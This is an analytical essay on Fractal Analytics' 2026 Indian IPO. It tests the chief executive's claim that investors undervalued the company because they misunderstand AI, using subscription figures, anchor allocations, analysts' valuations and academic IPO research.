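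Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt's *How Investment Bankers Determine the Offer Price and Allocation of New Issues* (1989) starts from the opposite problem, that institutions know more than the seller. A fund that thinks a share is worth ₹250 has reason to tell the bank ₹200, in the hope of buying it cheaply. To encourage honesty, the bank gives more shares to the funds that report high values and sets the price below what they reported, for example at ₹230, so that the ₹20 discount pays them for the information. A fund with a low opinion of the company doesn't need this payment, because it gains nothing by hiding its view. This is another reason to expect a small discount when investors' responses have pushed the price down.

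The arrangement works only if the bank can choose who gets the shares. In India, institutions that bid in the public offer receive shares in proportion to their bids, so the company and its banks can favour only the anchor investors. Fractal reserved 13.9 million shares for them, about 44% of the offer. Amit Bubna and Nagpurnanand Prabhala (2011), in *IPOs with and without Allocation Discretion*, studied Indian IPOs before and after the regulator took away banks' freedom to allocate shares. Book building was associated with less underpricing while banks had that freedom, and the benefit faded once they lost it. If Fractal's discount was a reward for helpful institutions, the company could reward the anchors most directly.

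### Whether the private valuation was inflated

Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev's *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality* (2020) examined 135 American unicorns and concluded that their reported valuations averaged 48% above fair value. The main reason is that a reported valuation applies the newest investors' share price to every share. Those investors often pay more because their shares carry special protections that ordinary shares lack, such as the right to be repaid before others or a guaranteed return if the company goes public. After correcting for this, Gornall and Strebulaev found that 65 of the 135 were worth less than $1 billion.

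This does not explain much of Fractal's lower share price. The July buyers bought existing ordinary shares from Apax, so none of the ₹1,110 they paid per share was for special rights issued by the company. Apax could have promised them some protection privately, but there is no sign that it did. A milder version of the problem does affect the $2.44 billion headline figure, which seems to include employees' stock options. These are worth less than shares because the holder normally has to pay to convert them.

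The price of ₹1,110 may have been too high for a different reason. Edward Miller (1977) argued in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Divergence of Opinion* that when investors disagree about a company and the sceptics cannot bet against it, the optimists set the price. In July, Apax had to find buyers for only about 6% of Fractal, and anyone who thought ₹1,110 was too high could decline. The IPO sold about 18% of the enlarged company, so Fractal probably had to attract investors who were less enthusiastic than the July buyers. The price could therefore have fallen even if no investor had changed their mind about the company.

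But buyers usually want a lower price for private shares because they are hard to sell. A listing removes that drawback, so with nothing else changed, Fractal's shares should have cost more in February than in July. The true markdown may therefore have been somewhat larger than 19%.

### Whether markets undervalue complicated companies

Some research supports Velamakanni's view of complexity. In *Innovative Originality, Profitability, and Stock Returns*, David Hirshleifer, Po-Hsuan Hsu and Dongmei Li (2018) rated American companies' patents as more original if they drew on a wider range of technologies. Companies with more original patents later earned higher profits, and their shares did better than expected, which suggests that investors had undervalued them. The effect was stronger for companies that were harder to value or received less attention. Hirshleifer and colleagues attribute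 it to investors' limited attention and distrust of complexity, which is close to what Velamakanni told Mint.

But complexity does not always lower a company's share price. *Complicated Firms*, by Lauren Cohen and Dong Lou (2012), compared companies that operate in one industry with conglomerates that operate in several. When news affected an industry, the conglomerates' share prices reacted later. The delay applied to both good and bad news, so investors sometimes overvalued the conglomerates and sometimes undervalued them. Fractal also advertised itself as a pure-play AI company, so investors who accepted that label should have seen it as one of the simpler companies.

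A fashionable label can raise the share price of a company that investors don't understand. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001) studied 95 companies that took internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. Their shares gained about 74% more than the market in the ten days around the announcement, whether or not they did much business online. Investors who knew little about AI could likewise have paid too much for Fractal. Velamakanni's claim therefore holds only if investors who didn't understand AI were also cautious about it, even though enthusiasm for AI had pushed up share prices elsewhere.

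None of these studies is about Indian AI companies. They make it plausible that complexity could lower a price, but they do not show whether it lowered Fractal's.

### The rival explanations and what each predicts

One rival explanation is that investors understood Fractal and thought it was an expensive services business. Another is bad timing. Vipul Bhowar of Waterfield Advisors, an Indian wealth adviser, told Reuters that the IPO had come when investors were worried about what tools like Anthropic's would do to data analytics and software businesses. Such investors would be marking Fractal down because of what they expected AI to do, which is nearly the opposite of the chief executive's claim. According to a Reuters report on Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics* page, a selloff in technology services stocks had also weakened the market for Indian IPOs, though one market participant thought investors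 would still back a good company at the right valuation. A third possible explanation is that the July buyers paid too much.

These explanations and Velamakanni's three claims lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Bids | Analysts' reasoning | Other listings | Later share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors do not understand AI | Strong from specialists, weak from everyone else | Vague or mistaken about what Fractal does | Indian AI companies sell for less than similar ones abroad | Rises as investors learn, even without better profits |
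| Investors lack comparisons | Hesitant, with many waiting for the anchors' lead | Very different peer groups and values | Later AI companies get better terms than early ones | Becomes steadier as more AI companies list |
| The company chose the discount | Far more than the shares on offer | ₹900 is cheap | Offers without a discount do worse | Well above ₹900 from the first day |
| Fractal is an expensive services business | Weak even at ₹900, including from institutions | Growth and margins do not justify the multiple | Companies with faster growth or more product revenue do better | Follows profits and growth |
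| It was a bad month for software shares | Weak for technology offers generally | Good company, bad time | Technology shares and offers fall together | Recovers when the sector does |
| The July price was too high | Sufficient at ₹900 | Fair value is near ₹900 or lower | Other companies also list below their private valuations | Stays below ₹1,110 |

Weak bidding would be evidence against the idea that the discount was deliberate, but it would fit most of the other explanations. The types of investors who bid are more informative than the amount of bidding. If specialist technology funds and foreign institutions also held back, a lack of understanding of AI would be a poor explanation.

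A later rise in the share price would be ambiguous too. If the price rose only as fast as profits, investors would be paying the same multiple as before, which would not suggest that they had learned anything about AI. If it rose along with other technology shares, a recovery from the bad month would be a better explanation. The clearest support for Velamakanni's explanation would be a rise in Fractal's multiple while similar companies' multiples stayed flat, especially if Fractal's growth had not improved.

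## Who bid for the shares, and at what price

Fractal sold its shares at ₹900, the top of the price band, but it needed 50 institutions to do so. They accounted for 82% of the shares bid for in the public offer. Individuals asked for little more than Fractal had set aside for them, and its own employees asked for less. Fractal Analytics published the final count in its allotment notice of 13 February 2026:

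| Class | Applications | Shares bid for | Shares reserved | Times subscribed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, without anchors | 50 | 40.53 million | 9.25 million | 4.38 |
| Non-institutional, above ₹1 million | 2,089 | 3.83 million | 3.08 million | 1.24 |
| Non-institutional, ₹200,000 to ₹1 million | 4,883 | 1.33 million | 1.54 million | 0.86 |
| Retail | 135,450 | 3.37 million | 3.08 million | 1.09 |
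| Employees | 4,884 | 0.48 million | 0.74 million | 0.65 |
| Total | 147,356 | 49.53 million | 17.69 million | 2.80 |

These figures include bids that later proved invalid. Without those, retail investors bid for only about 10,000 more shares than were available to them, so nearly all received the full number they had asked for. Most of the valid retail bids (83%) were for the minimum of 16 shares.

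### Why the total appears as both 2.66 and 2.80

Zerodha's *Fractal Analytics IPO*, a broker's page, gives total bids as 2.66 times the shares on offer. Its count of bids, 49.48 million shares, is almost the same as in the company's notice, but the number of shares on offer is different. Fractal was selling a fixed rupee value of shares, so a lower price would have meant selling more of them. The exchanges used the number for ₹857, the bottom of the price band, which was 18.58 million without the anchor portion. The company used the number for ₹900, the actual price, so its figure of 2.80 times is better.

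Both totals leave out the anchor investors, who had already bought 13.87 million shares. With their bids included, investors asked for about twice as many shares as were for sale.

### Three days of bidding

Bidding started slowly. Investors had bid for 9% of the shares by the end of the first day, according to Rediff's *Fractal Analytics IPO*, a PTI report based on exchange data, and for 20% by the end of the second, as Rediff reported the next day. On the last day, Reuters took a count at 1.39 pm, and Nahar (2026), in *Fractal Analytics IPO*, took another at 3.15 pm. With Zerodha's closing figures, and using the exchanges' count of shares on offer throughout, the demand built up like this:

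| Time | Institutions | Non-institutional | Retail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February, close | 0.02 or less | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 10 February, close | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 11 February, 1.39 pm | 2 | 0.45 | 0.77 | 1.47 |
| 11 February, 3.15 pm | 3.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 2.49 |
| 11 February, 5 pm | 4.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 2.66 |

About 93% of the demand came on the last day. Institutions had little reason to bid earlier, because bidding early doesn't get them more shares and waiting gives them two more days of news. Their timing is therefore weak evidence that they hesitated because they had no similar company to compare Fractal with. The retail figures are stronger evidence of hesitation, because individuals had been bidding since the first morning and still filled their portion only in the last two hours.

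### The grey market

Indian investors also trade IPO shares unofficially before they list. The grey-market premium is the amount these traders will pay above the offer price, and many people use it to forecast the first day's gain. Outlook Money's *Fractal Analytics IPO GMP* (2026) reports that Fractal's premium peaked at ₹180 on 3 February and fell to ₹13 by the morning of 9 February, when public bidding opened. Outlook Money put it at ₹8 the next day, and Nahar at ₹2 to ₹3 on the final afternoon of bidding.

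Zerodha warns that the premium is unreliable and that exchange data are a better guide to interest. The ₹180 peak is especially doubtful because Fractal didn't announce its price band until 4 February, so it isn't clear what price the premium was measured against. Still, the chief executive's explanation doesn't easily explain the fall, because investors' understanding of AI can't have got much worse in six days. News can change that quickly, and software shares were selling off around the world at the time.

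By the last day, these traders expected the shares to open at almost exactly the offer price, so they did not think the company had priced them too low.

### The anchor investors

Fractal sold 13.87 million shares to anchor investors on 6 February, all at ₹900, for ₹12.48 billion. Some reports counted 52 anchors, but that was the number of application forms; there were 41 investors. The notice divides the shares among them by type, and does the same for the institutions that bid in the public offer:

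| Type of institution | Anchor shares | Part of anchor shares | Shares from the public offer | Part of those shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian mutual funds | 5.28 million | 38% | 6.57 million | 69% |
| Foreign portfolio investors | 4.74 million | 34% | 2.00 million | 21% |
| Insurers | 2.79 million | 20% | 0.29 million | 3% |
| Alternative investment funds | 0.84 million | 6% | 0.03 million | under 1% |
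| Banks and finance companies | 0.22 million | 2% | 0.59 million | 6% |

Indian mutual funds were therefore the largest buyers in both parts. They bought 11.8 million shares, more than a third of the IPO. The company relied on Indian money more than the rules required, since mutual funds and insurers took 58% of the anchor shares and only 40% was reserved for them.

Entrepreneur India's *Fractal Analytics Raises INR 1,248 Cr from Anchor Investors Ahead of IPO* (2026) lists many of the anchor investors. SBI Small Cap Fund and the Life Insurance Corporation of India were among the largest Indian investors, and the foreign investors included Amundi, Allspring and the Kuwait Investment Authority. None of the listed funds is obviously a technology specialist. Two other foreign investors, Morgan Stanley Investment Funds and Goldman Sachs Bank Europe, share parent companies with banks that were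 running the sale, so their participation is a weaker independent endorsement.

The list also includes Trust Mutual Fund and two Neo funds. If they belong to the same groups as Trust Investment Advisors and Neo Asset Management, as the names suggest, some of the largest July buyers bought more shares at ₹900.

The anchor list is weak evidence of the "robust demand" that Outlook Business' *Fractal Analytics Mobilises ₹1,248 Cr from Anchor Investors* saw in it. The anchors bid for 14.5 million shares, only 4.5% more than they received, but they had probably discussed amounts with the banks beforehand, so their bids aren't a good measure of demand either. According to BasisPoint Insight's *The Anchor Investor Mirage in India's IPO Boom*, an anchor list shows that institutions were willing to pay the offer price, but not how much they think the company is worth or how long they will keep the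 shares. Fractal's anchors did at least accept some risk, since they had to hold half of their shares for 30 days after the allotment and the rest for 90.

Comparing the bids of Indian and foreign institutions is a fairly direct test of the claim that Indian investors in particular did not understand AI. Allotments in the public offer were roughly proportional to bids, so they imply that Indian mutual funds bid for about 27 million shares and foreign investors for about 9 million. If foreigners had understood Fractal better and seen a bargain, they should have bid for more. The test is imperfect because some foreign funds had already bought shares as anchors, and Indian mutual funds have become the bigger buyers of IPOs generally. New Kerala's *India's IPO Market Hits Record Rs 1.79 Lakh Cr in FY26* reports that they overtook foreign investors as the largest anchors for the first time that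 year. Still, nothing in the bids suggests that the lack of enthusiasm was particular to Indian investors.

### What the price cap hides

The allotment notice also lists the demand at every price in the band:

| Bid | Shares | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly ₹900 | 47.29 million | 90.21% |
| At cut-off (whatever the final price is) | 4.83 million | 9.22% |
| ₹857 to ₹899 | 0.30 million | 0.57% |

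(This adds up to 52.4 million shares, 2.9 million more than the count by class, probably because the exchanges' books included some bids that never became complete applications.)

The 90% of demand that came in at ₹900 may have included investors who thought a share was worth more. Suppose three funds value Fractal at ₹905, ₹1,000 and ₹1,200 a share. None may bid above the ₹900 cap, and a lower bid risks getting no shares, so all three bid ₹900. A fourth fund values the shares at ₹800, below the band's ₹857 minimum, so it doesn't bid. The demand table shows three identical bids and doesn't include the fourth fund.

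So the table can't show whether Fractal could have charged more. At ₹1,110, the price in July, the company could have sold the public part of the offer even if every other kind of bidder had dropped out, as long as the funds behind about 44% of the institutional bids were willing to pay that much. They may have been, but the institutional figure of 4.38 probably exaggerates what the funds wanted, because a fund that expects to receive only a quarter of the shares it bids for has reason to ask for four times as many as it wants.

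In the other classes, investors bidding ₹200,000 to ₹1 million did not take up all the shares reserved for them even at ₹900, and retail investors only just took up theirs. A higher price would almost certainly have left both classes undersubscribed. This weak demand counts against the idea that the shares were deliberately priced as a bargain, at least one that individuals could recognise, even though some brokers were recommending them.

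### How unusual the demand was

Demand was weak by Indian standards. KPMG's *IPOs in India* (2026) puts the average subscription for the 108 companies that listed on the main exchanges in FY26 at 39 times. Grant Thornton Bharat's *IPOs in India* gives the same average, down from 71 times in FY25, with falls among institutions, non-institutional bidders and retail investors. Grover's *Retail participation in IPOs sees sharp dip* (2025) reports that retail investors bid for an average of 27 times the shares reserved for them in the first 75 listings of 2025. The average IPO in FY26 drew 1.29 million retail applications, according to Asianet Newsable, nearly ten times as many as Fractal's.

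These averages overstate demand for the typical offer, because a small company selling few shares can easily attract bids for a hundred times as many. Large offers attract far fewer bids relative to their size. Finnovate (2026), a financial planning firm, found that the 20 largest IPOs of FY26 drew bids for an average of 14.6 times the shares on offer, and 11 of them drew less than 10 times. Institutions took most of the shares, while individuals showed little interest.

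In Fractal's IPO too, institutions outbid individuals, as they usually do when an offer is large, so the difference can be explained without reference to AI. Hyundai Motor India's 2024 IPO, almost ten times the size of Fractal's, attracted bids for only 1.93 times the shares on offer, according to *NSE IPO draws 5.71x bids, highest among India's top five public issues* (Khan, 2026). Indian investors presumably understand cars, so weak demand for an IPO does not by itself show that they don't understand the company's business.

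The size of Fractal's offer doesn't fully explain its weak result, though. The offer was less than twice the year's average size, and the National Stock Exchange's own IPO in September 2026 did twice as well while raising eight times as much.

Individuals had another reason to stay away. Many bid for IPO shares hoping to sell at a profit on the first day, and those profits had shrunk by early 2026. Rediff's *IPO Listing Gains Hit 7-Year Low* (2026) reports that the median first-day gain fell from 20.6% in FY25 to 4.1% in FY26. Fractal's grey-market premium was only a few rupees, so these investors could expect almost no first-day profit. They were avoiding simpler companies too. According to an October count in Moneycontrol Hindi's *IPO News* (2026), 15 of the year's more than 100 IPOs had failed to fill their retail portion, though Fractal filled its own.

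The gap between professionals and individuals is therefore poor evidence for the chief executive's explanation. We would expect a gap if he were right, but it would probably have appeared anyway. And if buyers had held back mainly because they didn't understand AI, the professionals should have been keen, but their subscription of 4.38 times was lukewarm too.

### The employees

Fractal's employees knew the business better than outside investors did and could buy shares at a discounted price of ₹815, but they bid for only 65% of the shares reserved for them. Valid bids covered just 52%. More than half of the 4,884 employee applications were invalid, for reasons not listed in the notice. The 2,174 valid applications equal about 38% of the company's September 2025 headcount of 5,722.

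A fifth of the employees who applied asked for the minimum of 16 shares, which cost them ₹13,040. A tenth asked for 608 shares, the largest amount on the list, which cost each of them almost ₹500,000. That tenth received 35% of all the shares that went to employees, which suggests that some insiders were very confident in the company or at least had money to invest.

The other employees may have had innocent reasons not to bid. Many already had a stake in the company through options they could exercise on 9.3 million shares, over 12 times the number reserved for employees in the IPO. Their salaries also depended on Fractal, so buying shares would have exposed their savings to the same risk as their income. Ordinary staff in the United States could not take part because the company offered shares there only to large institutional buyers.

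But the discount makes the shortfall in employee bids harder to dismiss. An employee who expected the shares to open at ₹900 stood to gain about 10% within days. If Fractal had been an obvious bargain that outsiders were too ignorant to see, its staff in India would have had the knowledge and the incentive to buy all the shares reserved for them, but they left nearly half unbought.

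## How analysts valued the company

The main alternative to Velamakanni's explanation is that investors understood Fractal and thought ₹1,110 a share was too much for a company that mostly sells its employees' time. Analysts' reports help test this because analysts have to decide what kind of company Fractal is, which companies to compare it with and what its shares are worth. Most treated it as a technology services company with some promising software, but they disagreed about how much the software and AI expertise added to its value.

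### What the accounts showed

Bidders could examine three full years of accounts. This table combines the company's figures with calculations by two brokers, ICICI Securities and PL Capital:

| | FY23 | FY24 | FY25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | ₹19.9 billion | ₹22.0 billion | ₹27.7 billion |
| Profit or loss before tax and exceptional items | −₹2.1 billion | −₹0.25 billion | ₹2.1 billion |
| Profit or loss after tax | ₹1.9 billion | −₹0.55 billion | ₹2.2 billion |
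| Staff costs, without share options | 81.1% of revenue | 79.1% | 72.5% |
| Research and development | 5.8% of revenue | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Ten largest clients | 51.1% of main-segment revenue | 54.6% | 53.8% |

Fractal's ordinary business made money in only one of the three years. The FY23 profit came from an exceptional gain of ₹5.24 billion, according to the income statement in ICICI Securities' *Capturing AI Revolution with Enterprise Solutions* (2026). *Scaling AI-Led analytics, improving unit economics* (Thakkar and Chavan, 2026), PL Capital's first report on the company, shows that revenue grew from $30 million in FY15 to $327 million in FY25, but that operations lost money in seven of those eleven years, even before deducting depreciation, interest and tax.

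In the most recent half-year, April to September 2025, revenue rose by 19.9%, but profit fell from ₹729 million to ₹709 million and operations used ₹214 million of cash. *Is AI cannibalizing smartphones and laptops?*, an issue of Zerodha's newsletter The Daily Brief that also covered the IPO, advised investors to watch how quickly Fractal turned its work into cash. The warning was fair, but cash flow is usually weak in the first half. Operations brought in only ₹79 million in the same months of 2024, and almost ₹4 billion over that full year.

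Fractal also depended on a few customers, and 65% of its revenue came from the United States. Losing one big American client would have hurt the company even if its AI was valuable.

Fractal's reported profits depend partly on how it accounts for research spending. In the last quarter of 2025, it counted research spending worth 4.1% of revenue as an expense and recorded a further 2.8% as an asset, which spreads that cost over later years, according to PL Research's *Fractal Analytics (FRACTAL IN)* (2026). If it had counted all the spending as an expense that quarter, its operating margin would have been about 12% instead of 15%.

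### How much of the revenue came from software

Before the IPO, Fractal did not disclose how much of its revenue came from software. The Daily Brief called this figure the one thing investors really cared about, because licences and subscriptions can bring in money year after year without a matching rise in staff.

Software sold separately probably brought in about 2% or 3% of Fractal's revenue. The Fractal Alpha segment earned ₹644 million in FY25, or 2.3% of the group's revenue, but some of that came from a training business. In the main segment, most clients paid fees for services. A few had switched to subscriptions for the Cogentiq platform, but Thakkar and Chavan describe the amount as "very marginal". Fractal may also have included software in service contracts without charging for it separately.

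Velamakanni later said that 60% of revenue came from contracts for staff time. The other 40% was not necessarily from software, because a client can also pay for a finished piece of work that Fractal's staff produce.

Revenue per employee supports the same conclusion. Fractal brought in about $63,000 a year per employee, slightly less than the Indian IT companies Coforge and Persistent Systems. Palantir, Velamakanni's preferred comparison, brought in about $1.01 million.

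Fractal Alpha could change this in time, since it keeps about 80% of its revenue after direct costs. But its revenue fell 44% in FY25, and even Thakkar and Chavan, who recommended the shares, expected it to provide only 3.7% of the group's revenue by FY28. An investor who bought Fractal as a software company was paying for software revenue well beyond the usual forecasts.

Fractal differs from ordinary IT services firms, which mostly build and maintain the systems a business runs on. It helps clients decide what to do, such as what price to charge or which shops to stock. The Daily Brief concluded that it was "part services, part AI". The newsletter also pointed out that most work in Fractal's market consists of preparing data, and that better AI tools could let clients do more of the work themselves, a risk Fractal had acknowledged in its disclosures. An investor could accept that the company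 was good at AI and still worry that AI would shrink its business.

### The case for a higher price

Fractal's existing clients tended to spend more each year. Its net revenue retention, which compares what a group of clients spends in one period with what the same clients spent in the period before, was 121% in FY25, so their spending rose by about a fifth. The top ten clients had been with the company for more than eight years on average. Growth from existing clients costs less to win than growth from new ones, and it suggests that clients find the work useful. But net revenue retention had fallen to 114% in the half-year before the IPO.

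Fractal Analytics told bidders that it had also grown faster than its market, with revenue rising 18.0% a year from FY23 to FY25, against 11.0% for the worldwide market in outsourced data, analytics and AI work. Growth would have been faster without Neal Analytics, an American business that Fractal had bought for about $50 million. Neal's yearly revenue fell from $25 million at the time of the purchase to about $12 million in FY24. Thakkar and Chavan put Fractal's growth that year at about 20% without Neal, compared with 10.6% with it. The weak rupee raised the 18.0% figure, and in dollars Fractal's revenue grew by about 15% a year.

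Another argument for the shares was that revenue was growing faster than headcount. If that continued, Fractal would look less like a consultancy and more like a software company. In FY25, revenue rose by 26% and headcount by 13%. But in the prospectus's half-year figures, headcount rose by 20.3% between September 2024 and September 2025, slightly more than revenue. Fractal may have been hiring ahead of new work, but bidders had only FY25 as evidence that its revenue could grow faster than its staff.

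Morgan Stanley saw Fractal's gross margin, the 47% of revenue left after direct costs, as a sign of quality. That figure depends on which employees' salaries count as direct costs. Thakkar and Chavan deducted all salaries and arrived at 27.5% for FY25. Most of the difference comes from the salaries of people who don't work directly on client projects, and those salaries also reduce the profit left for investors.

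Fractal had also built its own AI models. Kalaido.ai creates images from text, Vaidya.ai answers medical questions, and Fathom-R1-14B is a model for mathematical reasoning. These models show technical skill but are weak evidence that Fractal had something rivals could not copy. Fractal made Fathom by further training a free model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and ICICI Securities put the cost of that training at $499. Kalaido was available to the public but was not yet earning money.

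### Whether any listed company was comparable

In its prospectus, Fractal Analytics gave no P/E ratios for similar companies because it considered its business model unique among listed companies. It said that large IT companies sell many other services and have fewer patents for their size, and that specialist analytics firms do bespoke work and have little AI software of their own. Software companies, it said, mainly sell licences and offer services to support them, while Fractal also sells services on their own.

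These differences are real, but they only show that no other company is identical to Fractal, which is true of most companies. A useful comparison needs similar customers, costs and prospects, and PL Capital found several candidates. The table uses the figures in Thakkar and Chavan, except for Palantir's P/E, which is the one Iyer gave for February 2026. EBITDA is profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation:

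| Company | Main business | Yearly growth in dollar revenue, FY23 to FY25 | EBITDA margin, FY25 | Revenue per employee | P/E, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractal | In dispute | 15% | 12.7% | $63,000 | 71 |
| Latent View | Analytics services | 22% | 23.8% | $66,000 | 43 |
| Coforge | IT services | 20% | 16.6% | $67,000 | 47 |
| Persistent Systems | IT services | 17% | 17.2% | $65,000 | 60 |
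| Palantir | AI software | 42% | 32.2% | $1,014,000 | 343 |

(Palantir's growth and margin are for calendar years.)

Fractal was growing more slowly than the three Indian companies and had lower margins, yet its shares cost more relative to profits. Acquisitions may account for some of the other companies' growth, and Fractal's profits had more room to rise because they were so low. Even so, investors could have asked for a lower price based on these figures, regardless of how much they knew about AI.

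Latent View is the hardest company to dismiss as a peer. It is a listed Indian company that sells analytics to large, mostly American clients, which is very close to what Fractal does, though it is less than a third of Fractal's size. If Fractal had named it in the prospectus, bidders would have seen a P/E of 43 beside Fractal's 67, so Fractal had an obvious interest in naming no peers. Velamakanni's complaint that investors had no AI companies to compare Fractal with is therefore only partly convincing, since Fractal itself named none in the prospectus.

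### The same profit at three multiples

Suppose three investors agree that Fractal earns ₹13.36 a share, its diluted figure for FY25. One regards it as an IT services company, one as an analytics company and one as an AI software company, and each uses the multiple for that category in February 2026. The IT services multiple here is the average for Coforge, Persistent and Mphasis, another Indian firm, whose P/E was 27.5. The last column repeats the exercise with earnings of ₹18.72 a share for the latest four quarters, as listed by Google Finance's *Fractal Analytics Ltd* in September 2026:

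| Category | Multiple | Value at ₹13.36 a share | Value at ₹18.72 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT services | 44.8 | ₹599 | ₹839 |
| Analytics (Latent View) | 43.3 | ₹578 | ₹811 |
| AI software (Palantir) | 343 | ₹4,582 | ₹6,421 |
| Fractal's actual price | 67.4 in February, 43.9 in September | ₹900 | ₹821 |

Valuing Fractal as an IT services company or as an analytics company gave almost the same result, but valuing it as an AI software company gave a figure nearly eight times as high. Palantir is an extreme case, and many AI software companies have no profits to multiply, but giving even a small weight to the AI software comparison raises the valuation considerably. An investor who valued 92% of Fractal's profit at the IT services multiple and 8% at Palantir's would arrive at about ₹900. Raising the 8% to 13% gives ₹1,110, the July price. The whole markdown could therefore reflect a modest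 change of opinion about what kind of company Fractal was.

By September, Fractal traded at about the same multiple as an Indian services company had in February. The other companies' multiples will have moved since then, so the comparison is only approximate.

The choice of comparison mattered even within IT services, where multiples ranged from 27.5 for Mphasis to 60.4 for Persistent. At Persistent's multiple, Fractal would have been worth ₹807 a share in February, still less than the IPO price of ₹900. Investors who paid that price were already treating Fractal as better than any of these firms, or expecting its profits to grow much faster.

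### What brokers said before the sale

The brokers that reviewed the offer in February mostly liked the company but had doubts about the price. Sushil Finance called the issue "very aggressively priced" but still recommended it to investors who could accept high risk. GEPL Capital calculated a multiple of 79, above SBICAP's 74, and recommended buying, citing Fractal's clients, improving finances and leading position in AI. India Infoline described the price as a premium to listed IT and analytics companies and thought the shares suited long-term investors.

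ICICI Securities gave no rating. Its analysts saw Fractal as a long-term growth company "within the Indian IT universe" and thought its main opportunity was selling more of its platforms.

These reviews give little support to the idea that professionals did not understand AI. They describe the products in some detail and mention the same risks as the prospectus. But several recommend buying at a high multiple without working out what a share is worth, so they are not strong evidence of careful valuation.

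### PL Capital's ₹1,260

On 16 February, the day trading began, Thakkar and Chavan of PL Capital rated the shares a buy with a target of ₹1,260, 40% above the IPO price. They expected EBITDA to reach ₹8.73 billion in FY28 and valued the business at 22 times that amount, or ₹192 billion. Adding the roughly ₹22 billion in cash and investments they expected Fractal to have by then, and dividing by 172 million shares, gives about ₹1,245, close to their target.

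The valuation depends mostly on the multiple of 22. The same report lists FY28 EBITDA multiples for Latent View, Coforge, Persistent and Mphasis. They average 14.8, and the highest is 20.1. Applied to PL Capital's own profit forecast, the average multiple gives a value of about ₹880 per Fractal share, and the companies' average FY28 P/E gives about ₹680. PL Capital justified the higher multiple with a forecast that EBITDA would grow 31% a year. An investor who accepted that forecast but valued Fractal like these companies would have found ₹900 about right, or expensive.

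PL Capital was also optimistic about other companies, with price targets 38% above the market price for Latent View and 31% above for Coforge. It seems to have thought that Indian technology shares in general were cheap that month, which fits the bad-timing explanation better than the claim that investors do not understand AI.

PL Research cut its target price for Fractal to ₹1,110 in March and ₹1,040 in May, when Thakkar and Chavan (2026), in *Fractal Analytics (FRACTAL IN)*, also lowered their rating from buy to hold. They now expected FY28 revenue of ₹44.9 billion, 13% less than they had forecast in February. The company's margins had improved, but revenue from technology, media and telecoms clients had dropped by 14% in a quarter, which PL Research attributed to problems with particular clients. The analysts lowered their valuation because of sales, and their view of the company's AI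 had little to do with it.

### Other valuations since the listing

| Date in 2026 | Broker | Part of a group that managed the IPO? | Rating | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | PL Capital | No | Buy | ₹1,260 |
| March | Goldman Sachs | Yes | Neutral | — |
| March | Morgan Stanley | Yes | Overweight | ₹964 (in May) |
| 13 May | PL Capital | No | Hold | ₹1,040 |
| August | Kotak | Yes | Buy | ₹1,000 |
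| 12 November | Emkay Global | No | Buy | ₹1,000 |

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley began covering Fractal in March, according to a Reuters summary on Zerodha's page. Goldman Sachs estimated Fractal's potential market at $328 billion and expected the company's revenue to grow by 20% a year until FY30, but it rated the shares neutral. This is close to what the rival explanation predicts, since Goldman's analysts understood the business and expected rapid growth but still did not think the shares were a bargain.

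Morgan Stanley was more positive and rated the shares overweight, meaning that investors should hold more of them than usual. But it too placed Fractal in technology services, calling it a "challenger" there. It calculated a price of 27 times expected FY28 earnings, which it considered near the top of the range for similar companies but justified by Fractal's growth. In May, when the shares had risen to almost ₹1,100, Morgan Stanley's target was ₹964.

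Analysts at the three banks that helped run the sale may have been reluctant to criticise a client, and a critical report would also have embarrassed colleagues who had just sold the shares at ₹900. Goldman Sachs's neutral rating is therefore more informative than the favourable ratings from Morgan Stanley and Kotak.

In June, Mint's *Fractal Analytics: an AI leader, or expensive IT bet?* (2026) put the shares at about 40 times expected FY27 earnings and warned that valuations matter most when expectations are high. It raised ordinary concerns: the United States provided 68.4% of revenue in the latest quarter, the ten largest clients provided 51.9%, and revenue had grown by "only" 19% in FY26. Growth would have been 27.5% without the technology, media and telecoms clients, so someone who thought those clients' problems were temporary could have seen the same figures as good news.

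Kotak set its target of ₹1,000 in August, when that was 24% above the market price. Moneycontrol Hindi's *Fractal Analytics Share Price* (2026) reports that, with Kotak, four of eight analysts had targets of ₹1,000 or more. Emkay Global, an Indian broker, began coverage in November with the same target. Investing.com's *Fractal Analytics Ltd (FRAL)* then listed nine analysts, of whom six recommended buying, two holding and one selling. Their average target was ₹986, about 20% above the market price.

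Most analysts therefore thought Fractal was worth more than investors were paying, and Velamakanni could reasonably take some comfort from that. But their targets were for a year ahead, and investors expect a return for waiting. Someone who thought ₹900 was a fair price in February 2026 and wanted a return of 12% a year would expect the shares to reach about ₹1,008 by February 2027. Most of the later targets are near or below that level, which suggests that the IPO price was about right and that the July buyers, at ₹1,110, had paid too much.

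## How other AI and technology listings fared

Fractal announced its price band on 4 February 2026, the day Indian IT shares had their worst fall in nearly six years. Bad timing may therefore explain its lower valuation more simply than the chief executive's account does. Other listings help to separate the two explanations, because some companies similar to Fractal listed in better times, and some with different businesses sold shares within weeks of it.

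### The software sell-off

The selling began in the United States. A fund that tracks American software shares fell by 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Singapore. On Friday 30 January, the American AI developer Anthropic released plug-ins for Claude Cowork, its AI agent for office work. The plug-ins automate tasks in law, sales, marketing and data analysis. The selling spread the following Tuesday, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18%, the British data company RELX by 14% and the financial data firm FactSet by 10.5%.

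Singh and Ahmed reported for Reuters on 5 February that American software and data companies had lost about $1 trillion in value since 28 January. That period began two days before Anthropic's plug-ins appeared, so the plug-ins worsened a fall that had already started.

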